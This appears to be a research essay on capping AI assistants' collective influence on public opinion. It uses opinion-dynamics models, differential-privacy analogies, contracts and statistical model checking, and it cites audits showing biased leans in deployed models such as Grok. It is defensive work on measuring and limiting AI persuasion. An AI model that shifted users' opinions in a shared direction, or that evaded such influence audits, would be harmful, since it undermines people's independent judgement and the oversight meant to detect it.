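Each person's share is their share of influence without the assistant. In a balanced network, the shift is the average push divided by λ. A developer could then keep the average push on each question below 0.015 and allow larger pushes on individual users.

A limit on the mean does not restrict changes in the variance. Even a limit of 0.05 on each person's shift would allow settled opinions of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 to become 0.15, 0.35, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.85. The variance would fall from 0.080 to 0.058, well below the 90% floor. The standard deviation can't change by more than the largest individual shift, so a limit of about 0.014 per person would keep the variance of this group within the 10% band. This limit reduces e from 0.015 to about 0.004.

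Assistants from different companies may not push users' opinions independently. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even across companies. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found that most pairs of models also tended to lean the same way on matters of opinion.

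In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 events that had already been decided. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77. That figure overstates their shared bias because each error is a forecast minus the same outcome, 0 or 1, so even two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors. But all three models overestimated the chance of a "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which the shared outcomes can't explain.

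Spiro then looked for the models' influence in human forecasts on 179 questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's release. The human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but movement towards the truth explained the change. This is only weak evidence that the bias doesn't spread, because the test had a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The forecasters were also far more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to follow the models' answers.

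### Comparison with privacy budgets

Differential privacy is a method for publishing statistics without revealing much about any one person. It requires that changing one person's data can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of exp(ε), sometimes with a small allowance for exceptions. The number ε is called the privacy budget. The budgets of successive analyses add up, even if each analysis depends on earlier results, a property called composition. The guarantee weakens for larger groups, and a group of k people has a budget of kε, a property called group privacy.

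Composition also applies to influence, so a user's budget has to cover all their conversations together, including those in which the assistant adapts to what they said before. In *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, Cyffers (2025) describes how Apple's first system advertised a privacy budget of 1 but allowed a fresh budget of 16 every day, so within a few days the total was too large to guarantee much. Cyffers argues that what a budget covers, and for how long, matters more than its exact value. A cap per conversation with no limit on the number of conversations would likewise leave a user's total budget unlimited.

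Influence can fade, whereas leaked information can't be taken back, so an influence budget can renew at every step. But any part of the influence that doesn't fade needs a lifetime budget. If 15% of every push were permanent, the permanent part of a monthly push of 0.015 would use up the whole limit of 0.05 in under two years.

Group privacy is a worst-case rule, like a budget that assumes all pushes go in the same direction, so it doesn't account for pushes that cancel. Differential privacy also gets its guarantee from random noise of a known size that the designers add. Nobody knows how to build a comparable limit into a conversation, so e has to be estimated from experiments and will always have a margin of error.

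### Comparison with contracts between parts of a system

Engineers who verify large systems often divide a requirement among the parts using assume-guarantee contracts. Each part guarantees something about its own behaviour, assuming the other parts behave in stated ways. Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka (2026), in *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions*, work out when meeting all the contracts ensures that the original requirement is met, and test their method on a simulated network of tanks.

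The main danger is circularity. Suppose assistants A and B must together keep their pushes below 0.015. A's contract requires it to stay below 0.010 if B stays below 0.005, and B's contract requires it to stay below 0.005 if A stays below 0.010. If both exceed their limits, neither has broken its contract, because each limit applies only while the other assistant stays within its own. Kanno and colleagues prove that a decomposition works exactly when each part's guarantee satisfies its neighbours' assumptions about it and there is no circle of parts that can break one another's assumptions. For influence budgets, the simple solution is to make the limits unconditional. Pushes add up in averaging models, so two assistants that each stay below 0.0075 always meet the joint limit.

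Contracts can also determine how much of the limit is left for a new assistant. *Pacti* (2023) describes an operation called the quotient, which uses the requirement for a whole system and the contracts of the existing parts to work out what the missing part must do. If the existing assistants may use 0.012 of the 0.015 limit, a new one gets 0.003.

Dividing an influence limit more finely makes it more conservative, because the limit for each part has to allow for the worst case in the others. If a developer divides the budget equally among ten conversations but only one of them concerns the question at issue, nine tenths of the budget goes unused.

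The comparison is weak in one respect, because people's behaviour isn't guaranteed as a component's is. The worked budget assumes that λ is at least 0.3, but users may not meet that assumption. A contract imposes no duty once its assumption fails, so if the true λ were 0.1, a developer that kept e at 0.015 would have honoured its contract even if opinions shifted by as much as 0.15.

### Dividing the budget among users

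Suppose 90% of users discuss a question with the assistant twice per step and 10% discuss it 82 times, an average of ten. The table compares three ways to divide the budget, assuming that λ = 0.3, everyone hears the population's average opinion, and every push is in the same direction.

| Rule | Settled shift of light users | Settled shift of heavy users | Shift in the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each user gets 0.015 per step | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
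| Each conversation gets 0.0015, based on average use | 0.038 | 0.158 | 0.050 |
| Each conversation gets 0.00018, based on the heaviest use | 0.005 | 0.019 | 0.006 |

An equal budget per user is the only one of the three options that protects heavy users without making the limit far stricter than necessary. But it requires a sensitive record of how often each person has discussed the question, perhaps across several products. Privacy systems face a similar choice. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) notes that limiting each user's total contribution discards some of the heaviest users' activity and so distorts the statistics.

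Equal budgets also assume that the same conversation has the same effect on everyone. Li and colleagues warn that persistent memory and growing personal profiles could strengthen the feedback between an assistant and its user. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) reports group simulations, with language models in place of people, in which an assistant had more influence when its replies drew on users' profiles. Tailoring added less than half a point in the large experiments on real people, but the assistant had no history with those participants. A budget based on such experiments might be too large for someone who has used the same assistant for years.

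Another option is to give well-connected people a smaller budget. In the group of Ana, Ben and Cara, with λ = 0.3, a push of 0.01 at every step moves the group's mean by 0.015 if only Ben is pushed, but by 0.009 if only Ana is. If the assistant didn't push Ben at all, it could push each of the others by 0.027 instead of 0.015 and still keep the mean within 0.05. But the total push would rise by only a fifth, Ben's assistant could never change his mind, and the other two would each shift by 0.059, which is more than the individual limit.

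*Limits of Personalizing Differential Privacy Budgets* (Cyffers and Ziani, 2026) gives a similar result for privacy. It compares fully personalized budgets with a simple rule that leaves out the people with the strictest requirements and treats everyone else alike. When some data are private and the rest public, the simple rule's error in estimating an average is at most twice that of the best personalized method considered. With two levels of privacy it is at most four times that of the best method, and with many levels the gap can grow further.

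I would start with one limit on AI assistants' influence over most users and a lower one for the few with very large followings, who are also the obvious targets for manipulation. *Opinion Manipulation in Social Networks* (2016) models how someone with a fixed sum can most efficiently pay members of a group to express a different opinion.

### Useful persuasion that a budget would forbid

An assistant that corrects a common mistake pushes nearly everyone in the same direction, which the budget is meant to prevent. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that assistants should be accurate even when users would rather hear their misconceptions repeated. They note, for example, that people in rich countries tend to underestimate how many of the world's children are vaccinated. If the average belief on such a question is 0.5 and the evidence supports 0.9, an assistant with a 5% influence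 share would raise the average only to 0.52.

A budget also doesn't account for how an assistant changes someone's mind. It would allow a lie that moves people by one point but forbid a sound argument that moves them by three. Factual questions therefore need the error measure described earlier instead of a budget, and all questions need a separate rule requiring honesty. Kazeev and Phan point out that people often confuse moral claims with factual ones, which makes the two kinds of question harder to separate.

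Some users also want to be persuaded. Someone who asks for the best case for nuclear power should get a strong argument, even if it moves them by ten points. A limit on the average push could allow this, because other users will ask for the case against. It would still catch an assistant that argued better for one side, if evaluators adjusted for how many people asked for each.

### Monitoring the average lean

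The developer therefore has to monitor the average lean across many conversations. Tsirtsis and colleagues' audit of Grok shows that outsiders can do part of this with modest resources. They found that Grok supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones, by 24 percentage points. When they removed X's guidelines one at a time, they found that the one about mainstream narratives accounted for about 20 of those points. A developer could repeat this test before every change to a model's instructions.

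Evaluators should also check that their measure can detect a bias they have introduced deliberately. Tsirtsis and colleagues did this by telling Google's gemma-3-12b-it to support liberal or conservative views, with varying strength, before it edited posts. The measured biases moved in the expected directions, and the model's bias in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed as the instructions became more conservative.

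A developer still has to convert a lean in the text into a shift in opinions, which means asking users what they think. Randomized response, a survey technique from 1965, would let the developer do this without learning any one person's opinion for certain. Each user privately tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and answer yes or no according to the second toss. With a million answers and an evenly divided public, estimated support would have a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points, compared with 0.05 if everyone answered truthfully. That is precise enough to detect an average shift of 1.5 points between users of two versions of an assistant.

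## Guarantees that hold whichever opinion model is right

An influence budget derived from the Friedkin-Johnsen model protects people only if they behave as that model assumes. To see how much the choice of model matters, we can analyze the same assistant under four opinion models.

Five people start with opinions of 0.2, 0.25, 0.3, 0.65 and 0.75. The assistant's opinion is always 0.5, and its weight β is 0.05. In the DeGroot and Friedkin-Johnsen models, each person divides the rest of their social attention equally among all five people, including themselves, and λ is 0.3 in the Friedkin-Johnsen model. In the Hegselmann-Krause model, people are influenced only by opinions within 0.24 of their own, including the assistant's. The repulsion model is the same, except that anyone more than 0.24 from the assistant moves away from it by 5% of the gap.

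| Model | Final opinions without the assistant | Final opinions with the assistant | Change in the average | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeGroot | 0.43 for all | 0.50 for all | +0.07 | Capture |
| Friedkin-Johnsen | 0.361, 0.376, 0.391, 0.496, 0.526 | 0.368, 0.383, 0.398, 0.503, 0.533 | +0.007 | Partial shift |
| Hegselmann-Krause | 0.25 for three, 0.70 for two | 0.50 for all | +0.07 | Merged camps |
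| Repulsion | 0.25 for three, 0.70 for two | 0 for three, 0.50 for two | −0.23 | Backlash |

In the Hegselmann-Krause model, only the person at 0.3 in the lower camp hears the assistant at first, but this person gradually brings the other two within range, and the camps merge at the sixteenth step. In the repulsion model, the other two move away from the assistant and pull the person at 0.3 with them, and all three reach 0, also at the sixteenth step.

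A developer who used only the Friedkin-Johnsen model would report that the assistant moves the average opinion by less than 0.01. Two of the other models predict a shift ten times as large, and the repulsion model predicts a shift thirty times as large in the opposite direction.

Models in the same family can also disagree. *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* (2025) uses a version of the Friedkin-Johnsen model in which each discussion starts from the final opinions of the last one. The average in our example would then be 0.477 after ten discussions and would end at 0.5, so the partial shift becomes capture. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compares the two main bounded confidence models for very large populations with evenly spread starting opinions. Full consensus requires ε above about 0.2 in the Hegselmann-Krause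 model if everyone can hear very many others, but above 0.5 in the Deffuant-Weisbuch model. *Mass media and heterogeneous bounds of confidence in continuous opinion dynamics* (2014) adds the same media source to both models and finds similar results unless the source is very strong, when it persuades fewer people in the Hegselmann-Krause model.

### What every averaging model guarantees

A guarantee is more dependable if it rests on a property that a whole class of models shares. In averaging models, each person's next opinion is a weighted average of current opinions, their own starting opinion and the assistant's position, with no negative weights. All such models have the interval property, meaning that opinions stay between the lowest and the highest of the starting opinions and the assistant's position.

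To prove this, let L be the lowest of these numbers and H the highest, and suppose that everyone's opinion is between L and H at some step. A person's next opinion is a weighted average of numbers that are all at least L, with weights that sum to 1, so it is also at least L. By the same argument, it is at most H. Everyone's opinion is between L and H at the start, so the same holds at every later step.

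The proof doesn't depend on where the weights come from. They can change at every step, depend on people's opinions or be random, so the proof covers the DeGroot, Friedkin-Johnsen, bounded confidence and voter models. It also covers Hegselmann's variant in which people become more closed-minded as they listen to radicals. The assistant's opinion can change too, as long as it stays between L and H. An aggregator that learns from its users meets this condition.

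Gadducci, Olarte and Valencia (2025), in *A Constraint Opinion Model*, describe a broad class of models with cognitive biases in which person i's next opinion is

xᵢ + the sum over j of wᵢⱼ × bᵢⱼ × (xⱼ − xᵢ)

Here bᵢⱼ is a discount between 0 and 1 that may depend on both people's opinions. The weight on person j is wᵢⱼbᵢⱼ, and the remaining weight goes to person i's own opinion. The remaining weight can't be negative because no discount exceeds 1, so these are averaging models as well.

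Repulsion gives some opinions a negative weight, which breaks the proof. In our example, three people ended at 0 although nobody had started below 0.2. Vaz Martins, Pineda and Toral (2010), in *Mass media and repulsive interactions in continuous-opinion dynamics*, had to add a rule that resets any opinion below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1. An AI editor that exaggerates what people write can also push opinions outside their starting range, even without repulsion.

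A weaker version of this guarantee holds in Claudio Altafini's model of hostility, described by Proskurnikov and Tempo, in which an opponent's opinion counts with its sign reversed. Nobody can get further from the neutral point than the most extreme person was at the start. If the neutral point is 0.5 and everyone starts between 0.6 and 0.9, opinions stay between 0.1 and 0.9.

The interval property rules out very little. In our example, it allows all five people to end at 0.2 or at 0.75, and it allows the variance to rise from 0.051 to 0.073. If one person starts at 0 and another at 1, as in any large population, it rules out nothing. Leaving out a few extreme people doesn't fix this, because in a DeGroot group one person who stays at 0 can bring everyone else to 0. The property is useful when opinions start close together. If everyone rates a vaccine's safety between 0.6 and 0.9 and the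 assistant's rating is 0.8, no one can fall below 0.6 in any averaging model.

### How likely repulsion is

The evidence for repulsion is mixed, as Chuang and Rogers point out. The Groningen and British experiments described earlier don't support it. But *When Pull Turns to Shove* (2020) cites a field experiment by Bail and colleagues in which politically active Twitter users saw 24 tweets a day from prominent members of the opposing party. The tweets pushed them away from that party over a month. Wise and colleagues also suggest, based on an exploratory reading of their transcripts, that people with more extreme views may become entrenched when a chatbot disagrees with them.

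Even if repulsion is common, it needn't cause a backlash against the assistant. In the model of Vaz Martins and colleagues, people whose opinions are within ε of each other attract or repel each other, as set at random for each pair, and a fixed message attracts anyone within ε of it. When all pairs attract and ε is below 0.28, the message can't capture the whole population. When ε is 0.1 and about 30% of pairs repel, opinion camps start to break up, their members drift within ε of the message, and a frequent message can capture everyone. Repulsion can therefore produce backlash or capture, depending on whether people are repelled by the assistant or by one another.

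### A model that contains other models

Another approach is to build a model whose possible behaviours include those of the other models. Anything that holds for all its behaviours then holds in each of those models. *Unified Opinion Dynamic Modeling as Concurrent Set Relations in Rewriting Logic* (Olarte, Ramírez and colleagues, 2024) defines such a model, called the hybrid model.

The model starts with a network of people joined by weighted links, including links from people to themselves. At every step, any non-empty set of links may be active. Each person with active incoming links adopts the weighted average of the opinions those links come from, with the weights rescaled to sum to 1. Everyone else keeps their current opinion. The model doesn't specify how likely each set of links is to be active.

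Every step of the DeGroot model is a possible step of the hybrid model (Theorem 1), because the hybrid model can activate all the links at once.

Gossip models, in which one person hears one other person at a time, are harder to include in the hybrid model. When only the link from v to u is active, the hybrid model makes u adopt v's opinion completely, whereas in a gossip model u moves only part of the way. By Theorem 2, the hybrid model includes the gossip model if each person has a link to themselves, is influenced by at most one other person, and has incoming weights that sum to 1. Activating u's link to themselves together with the link from v then produces the partial move.

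Their example of six people who disagree about vaccines shows why the conditions matter. Person b, at 0.1, gives a weight of 0.6 to person a, who is at 0, and 0.4 to themselves. A gossip step moves b to 0.04, and so does a hybrid step with both links active. Two other people influence person c, who is at 0.15 and gives a weight of 0.4 to a, 0.2 to d and 0.4 to themselves. A gossip step with a moves c to 0.09. A hybrid step can move c to 0 or 0.075, but no choice of active links gives 0.09.

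A guarantee can depend on whether people average all their contacts' opinions at once or respond to one contact at a time, as in gossip models. Proskurnikov and Tempo describe a person with two stubborn acquaintances, whose opinions stay at 0 and 1. If this person moves halfway towards one of them, chosen at random, at every step, their opinion never settles and in the long run is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If they listened to both at once, they would settle at 0.5. The Friedkin-Johnsen model also has a gossip version, in which opinions averaged over time match the ordinary model's equilibrium. A limit on the long-run average therefore also holds in the gossip version, but a limit that must hold in every month may not.

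The hybrid model covers two more families with small additions. If everyone has equally weighted links to everyone, including themselves, then activating only the links between people whose opinions are within ε of each other gives a Hegselmann-Krause step. We can include the Friedkin-Johnsen model by giving each person a link to an extra network member who holds that person's starting opinion and never changes it.

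But the hybrid model allows so many different runs that few useful properties hold in all of them. Olarte and colleagues found that the DeGroot model brings their six people to a consensus of about 0.48, while two hybrid runs from the same starting opinions ended at 0 and 0.15. Their network has only 12 links, but each step has up to 4,095 possible next states. That is too many to search exhaustively over many steps, so they also used random simulation.

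The model is even less helpful for limiting an assistant. When a person's link to the assistant is the only one active, that person adopts its position completely, whether the weight β is 0.9 or 0.01. In the worst case, then, the assistant captures the person however small β is, so the model can't be used to set an influence budget.

### The worst case over a set of parameters

We can also keep one family of models and require a property to hold for every plausible value of its parameters. If a regulator caps an assistant's influence share at 10%, then β can be at most λ / (9(1 − λ)) in the fixed-source model.

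| What we assume about stubbornness | Largest β that keeps the share within 10% |
|---|---|
| λ is 0.6 | 0.167 |
| λ is 0.3 | 0.048 |
| λ is anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.012 |
| λ is anywhere from 0 to 0.6 | 0 |

To meet the cap for every λ from 0.1 to 0.6, the budget must be three quarters smaller than the one allowed for λ = 0.3. If we also include the DeGroot model, where λ = 0, only a ban meets the cap.

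Acemoglu and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the aggregator that learns from its users. In their Theorem 2, everyone follows the DeGroot model, and the population has a majority and a minority of known relative size. Homophily and each group's reliance on the aggregator are uncertain. Homophily is how many times more likely people are to have a link within their own group than across groups. Reliance can take any value between 0 and 1 for either group.

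If the majority is π times as large as the minority, the range of homophily has to start above 2π and end above 20π. For a majority twice as large, these bounds are 4 and 40. At a homophily of 40, members of the minority give 95% of their attention to their own side. Acemoglu and colleagues say that the bounds simplify the proof and aren't necessary.

They then look for training weights that, in all of these environments, bring the consensus closer to the average of everyone's starting evidence than it would be without the aggregator. When ρ is below some threshold, meaning that updating is fast, the set of such weights has zero size, so a developer who picked a weight at random would almost certainly miss it. Above the threshold, a range of weights works. The theorem proves that a threshold exists but doesn't give its value.

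An example shows why fast updating causes trouble. Suppose the majority is twice as large as the minority, homophily is 5, and two thirds of the training weight falls on the majority. The table gives the majority's weight in the consensus, calculated from their Theorem 1. The ideal weight is 0.667, and the weight without the aggregator is 0.759, so the aggregator helps if it brings the weight between 0.575 and 0.759.

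| Reliance on the aggregator | Fast updating (ρ = 0.1) | Slow updating (ρ = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority 0.5, minority 0.05 | 0.657 | 0.665 |
| Majority 0.05, minority 0.5 | 0.782 | 0.703 |

With fast updating, the aggregator helps when the majority relies on it more and harms when the minority relies on it more. Reducing the majority's training weight to 0.4 makes the second case pass, with a value of 0.697, but makes the first fail, with a value of 0.533. A weight of 0.5 narrowly passes in both cases, but it fails when the majority's reliance is 0.9 and the minority's is 0.01, where the value is 0.519.

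This result means that a developer who knows almost nothing about people's reliance on the aggregator can't choose weights that are safe in every case. It doesn't show that fast updating always makes learning worse. Survey data that narrowed the range of reliance might make a guarantee possible again, since the theorem doesn't cover narrower ranges.

### Weighting models by how well they fit

A worst-case analysis treats every model in the set as equally credible. An ensemble weights each model by how well it predicts data, and the probability that a property holds is the total weight of the models in which it holds. If models with 90% of the weight satisfy the variance band and the others don't, the band holds with probability 0.9, below the 0.95 that the specification requires.

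Researchers already make the comparisons that an ensemble needs. *Digital Twins for Opinion Dynamics* (2026) tests four classical models, including the DeGroot, Friedkin-Johnsen and Hegselmann-Krause models, on the same network and over the same validation period. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) fits a single equation to groups of language models, with adjustable terms for averaging, stubbornness, a constant bias and a preference for like-minded agents. It warns that if researchers also fit the influence matrix, the results don't separate the agents' behavior from the effects of their particular network.

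The weights can be badly misleading when the true model isn't in the set. Take Hana and Ivo, who started at 0.2 and 0.8 and had moved to 0.35 and 0.65 by the first survey. For the second survey, the DeGroot model predicts 0.425 for Hana and the Friedkin-Johnsen model 0.35. Suppose that people like her are in fact at 0.395 on average and move no further, so both models are wrong. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.13, each model's weight is proportional to

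exp(−(prediction − survey average)² / (2 × 0.13² / number of people surveyed))

With 25 people and a survey average of exactly 0.395, the ensemble gives the DeGroot model 70% of the weight. With 400 people, the odds in that model's favour are about 600,000 to 1. The extra data has made the ensemble almost certain that Hana and Ivo will eventually agree completely, when in fact about a third of their original disagreement will last.

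The true model probably lies outside the set. *Advancing Opinion Dynamics Modeling with Neural Diffusion-Convection-Reaction Equation* (2026) argues that the three classical models each cover one kind of influence: the DeGroot model covers neighbours, the Hegselmann-Krause model covers like-minded people anywhere, and the Friedkin-Johnsen model covers a person's own anchor. None covers how these influences interact, and averaging the models' forecasts doesn't supply the missing interactions.

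Averaging the models can also hide an important disagreement between them. In the earlier comparison of fifty conversations, one model predicted that the population would move 92% of the way to the assistant's position, and the other predicted 9%. With weights of 70% and 30%, the ensemble's average is 67%, which neither model predicts. I would use the weights only to drop models that clearly don't fit, then require the property to hold in each remaining model.

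### Breadth against strength

The more models a guarantee covers, the weaker it usually is. The table ranks sample properties by how many of the four model families satisfy them in the example with the five people and the assistant at 0.5.

| Property | DeGroot | Friedkin-Johnsen | Hegselmann-Krause | Repulsion | Families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one step, the assistant has moved nobody by more than 0.0125 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
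| Opinions stay between 0.2 and 0.75 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 3 |
| The gap between the two camps is never more than 0.05 wider than without the assistant | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 3 |
| The variance stays within 10% of its baseline | Yes | Yes | No | No | 2 |
| The average opinion shifts by at most 0.05 | No | Yes | No | No | 1 |
| A small enough β makes every final shift as small as we like | No | Yes | No | No | 1 |

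The variance band means little in the DeGroot model, because everyone reaches agreement whether or not the assistant is present, and the variance is zero in both cases. The ceiling on the gap depends on the assistant's position. With the assistant at 0.9, the gap in the Hegselmann-Krause model would widen from 0.45 to 0.65. Only the interval property is proved for every population in its three families.

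Every influence budget relies on the assumption in the last row, and only the Friedkin-Johnsen model supports it. In the Hegselmann-Krause model, the two people in the upper camp still move by 0.2 if we cut β from 0.05 to 0.01.

The property in the first row holds in all four families because it follows directly from β and the distance to the assistant, before people influence one another. It is also the only one that a randomized experiment on single conversations can test directly. A developer could commit to a limit of that kind without choosing a model. Any promise about a population's eventual opinions should name the models and the range of λ it depends on.

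## Checking collective claims by repeated simulation

A limit on collective effects usually includes a probability, such as the 0.95 in the variance floor described earlier. If chance decides who talks to whom, or when a question is in the news, a model has many possible histories, and the floor may hold in only some of them. To check the limit, we need to know how often it holds.

### Why nobody can examine every history

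The most thorough check is to have a computer work through every state the model can reach. The six-person hybrid model of Olarte and colleagues has up to 4,095 possible next states at each step, so it allows up to 16.8 million histories after two steps and about 10³⁶ after ten. Even the gossip model, where only one link is active at a time, has about 10³² possible sequences of 30 messages.

Rounding the opinions makes the number of states finite but still large. If opinions run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, six people have about a trillion possible states, and each extra person multiplies that by 101. *Approximate Simulation-Based Verification of Compatibility of the Friedkin-Johnsen Model with Binary Observations* (2026) constructs finite versions of the Friedkin-Johnsen model that approximately reproduce its behaviour. Methods like this may make exhaustive checks possible for small groups,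 but checking a population requires a method that takes less computation.

### Sampling histories instead

Statistical model checking means running a random simulation many times to test, with a stated error rate, whether a property holds often enough. It has five steps:

1. Write a simulator, which is a program that plays out one possible history each time it runs.
2. State a property that each run either meets or breaks. The variance floor qualifies because it covers a fixed 60 months. "Opinions eventually settle" doesn't, because no finite run could disprove it.
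3. Run the simulator many times with fresh random numbers and record whether each run meets the property.
4. Use the results to estimate the probability that the property holds, or to test whether it exceeds a threshold.
5. Report the answer together with its chance of being wrong.

For an estimate, the Chernoff-Hoeffding bound gives a sufficient number of runs:

runs = ln(2 / chance of error) / (2 × margin²)

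For a margin of 0.01 and a 5% chance of error, this is ln(40) / 0.0002, or 18,445 runs. The formula doesn't include the size of the population, so a simulation of a million people needs no more runs than a simulation of ten, though each run takes longer. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) recommend the more exact Clopper-Pearson interval in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*. It needs at most 9,701 runs for the same guarantee.

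If no run breaks the property, far fewer runs are enough to show that failures are uncommon. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 299 runs in a row without a failure would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. So 299 clean runs put the failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence, provided that the evaluator chose the number of runs in advance. An evaluator who starts again after every failure will eventually get 299 clean runs in a row from almost any simulator.

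Many tools make a subtler version of this mistake. They recalculate the margin of error after each run and stop as soon as it looks small enough, which makes their true error rate higher than the one they report. Budde and colleagues found that only two of the ten tools they examined used a sound method for reaching a chosen precision.

### Wald's test

Checking the variance floor requires only a yes-or-no answer, which usually takes fewer runs than an estimate. The statistician Abraham Wald devised a test that checks the evidence after every run, with error rates that account for the repeated checking. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) explains how to apply it to simulations.

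The evaluator chooses an indifference region around the threshold, in which either verdict is acceptable. For a threshold of 0.95, the region could run from 0.94 to 0.96. After each run, the evaluator calculates the ratio of the likelihood of the results so far if the true probability were 0.94 to their likelihood if it were 0.96. A run that meets the property multiplies this ratio by 0.94/0.96, or about 0.98, and a run that breaks it multiplies the ratio by 0.06/0.04, or 1.5.

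With a 5% error rate in both directions, the test stops with a pass when the ratio falls to 1/19 and with a fail when it reaches 19 (0.95/0.05). It therefore takes 140 clean runs in a row to pass, and each failure along the way adds about 19 to the number of clean runs needed. Eight failures in a row at the start are enough for a fail. *Distributed Parametric and Statistical Model Checking* (2011) states the stopping points as logarithms, which turns the multiplication into addition. (Legay and Delahaye's text swaps the two verdicts. A high ratio is evidence that the property fails.)

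The actual error rates can differ from the requested ones, but they are usually lower. In an example that Legay and Delahaye take from Håkan Younes, the evaluator asks for error rates of 20% and 10%. The guaranteed upper limits are 22.2% and 12.5%, and in 10,000 repetitions the actual rates were about 17.5% and 8.2%.

A developer may also want to know whether a new version of an assistant meets the property more often than the old one. *Stochastic Semantics and Statistical Model Checking for Networks of Priced Timed Automata* (2011) adapts another of Wald's tests to decide which of two probabilities is larger without estimating either.

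### Using the same luck in both worlds

The variance floor compares a world with the assistant to a world without it, so each test needs a pair of runs. If the two runs use different random numbers, chance differences between them can look like an effect of the assistant. For example, if a simulator draws the starting opinions of 200 people at random from 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, independently for each run, an assistant with no effect would break the 90% floor in about one pair in ten.

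Paired runs avoid this by using the same random numbers in both worlds. If X and Y are the outcomes in the two worlds, then

variance of (X − Y) = variance of X + variance of Y − 2 × covariance of X and Y

so the more closely the two worlds share their luck, the less noise is left in the difference. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, applied the idea to models of disease and needed less than a tenth as many simulations in some cases.

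Starting both runs from the same seed, the number that determines a computer's sequence of random numbers, isn't enough to make them comparable. Suppose that in the run with the assistant, the program draws one extra number to decide whether Ana consults it. Ben then gets the number meant for Cara, and everyone after him also gets the wrong number. From then on, the two runs differ for reasons unrelated to the assistant's influence.

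In *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026) solve this by calculating each random number from the seed and the identity of the event, such as "Ben, month 8, choice of friend". They also suggest a placebo test, which for an assistant would mean including it in the simulation with a weight of zero. Any difference between the two worlds then means the program has a fault, though finding no difference doesn't prove that it is correct.

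### What researchers have checked this way

Olarte and colleagues used statistical model checking on their example of six people who disagree about vaccines. In the gossip model, with every link equally likely to carry the next message, they estimated the probability of consensus as 0.348 within 20 messages and 0.587 within 30, at a 95% confidence level and a precision of 0.01. The example is too small to support conclusions about any public, but it shows that the method works on opinion models.

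Researchers have used it on much larger models of economies. MultiVeStA, a tool for statistical model checking, can control an existing simulator through three commands: reset it, advance it by one step and read off a quantity. The tool adds runs until the margin of error is small enough. (Budde and colleagues list its stopping rule among the unsound ones, so its true confidence may be lower than it reports.)

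In *Automated and Distributed Statistical Analysis of Economic Agent-Based Models* (2021), Vandin, Giachini and colleagues applied MultiVeStA to a model of households, firms and banks that earlier researchers had run 100 times. They needed up to 378 runs to reach the precision they wanted. With only 100 runs, a test comparing two versions of the economy was much more likely to miss a real difference in the number of bankruptcies.

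They also found an error in a published analysis of a betting market. The original researchers had discarded the first 90,000 steps of each simulation as a warm-up and concluded that three bettors could all keep some of the wealth in the long run, but a later mathematical proof shows that at most two can. The warm-up was too short, and MultiVeStA's automatic choice of warm-up gave results that matched the proof. Opinion models can also converge slowly. The DeGroot population with β = 0.01 would still be less than halfway to the assistant's position at the end of a 60-month simulation.

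Blando, Fagiolo and colleagues (*Statistical Model Checking of the Keynes+Schumpeter Model*, 2026) changed twelve settings of another economic model, one at a time, and fixed the required precision in advance. They needed an average of about 1,450 to 14,000 runs, depending on the setting and the quantity measured. They point out that changing one setting at a time can't show how settings interact.

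None of these models contains an AI system. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues, 2026) adds a language model to Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which people on a grid move to a random empty cell if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. All but one of the simulated people count similar neighbours by a fixed rule. The remaining person uses the language model to judge whether each neighbour is similar from a sentence that neighbour provides ("Sky is beautiful" from the blue group, "Fire is beautiful" from the red).

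They tested four sizes of the Qwen3.5 model on this task before the simulation. The two smallest sometimes misclassified neighbours or got stuck, while the two largest made no errors. The full simulation used a larger model. The share of satisfied people rose from about 0.65 to about 1 within 60 steps, as it did in the original, and statistical tests found no difference between the two simulations.

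That result is unsurprising, because only one person in about 320 used the language model, and that person's task was to reproduce the rule. The running time matters more. Twenty runs took about 2 seconds with the original and 8,917 seconds, or about two and a half hours, with the language model. At that speed, 299 runs would take 37 hours. If all 320 people used the language model and the calls ran one after another, 299 runs would take more than a year.

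### A full check of one assistant

Here is a complete check of an assistant that people consult about nuclear power. The simulator has 200 people, with starting opinions drawn at random from the five positions above. They follow the Friedkin-Johnsen model, and they split the weight they give to people's opinions equally between their own current opinion and the population's average. Their opinions settle before the assistant arrives. Each month there is a 2% chance that an event such as a reactor accident puts nuclear power in the news. Everyone consults the assistant in those months, giving it weight β, and nobody consults it in other months.

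Each pair of runs uses the same starting opinions and the same news months, with the assistant in one run and not in the other. The property is the 90% variance floor over 60 months. (The assistant's position doesn't matter here, because it shifts everyone by the same amount.)

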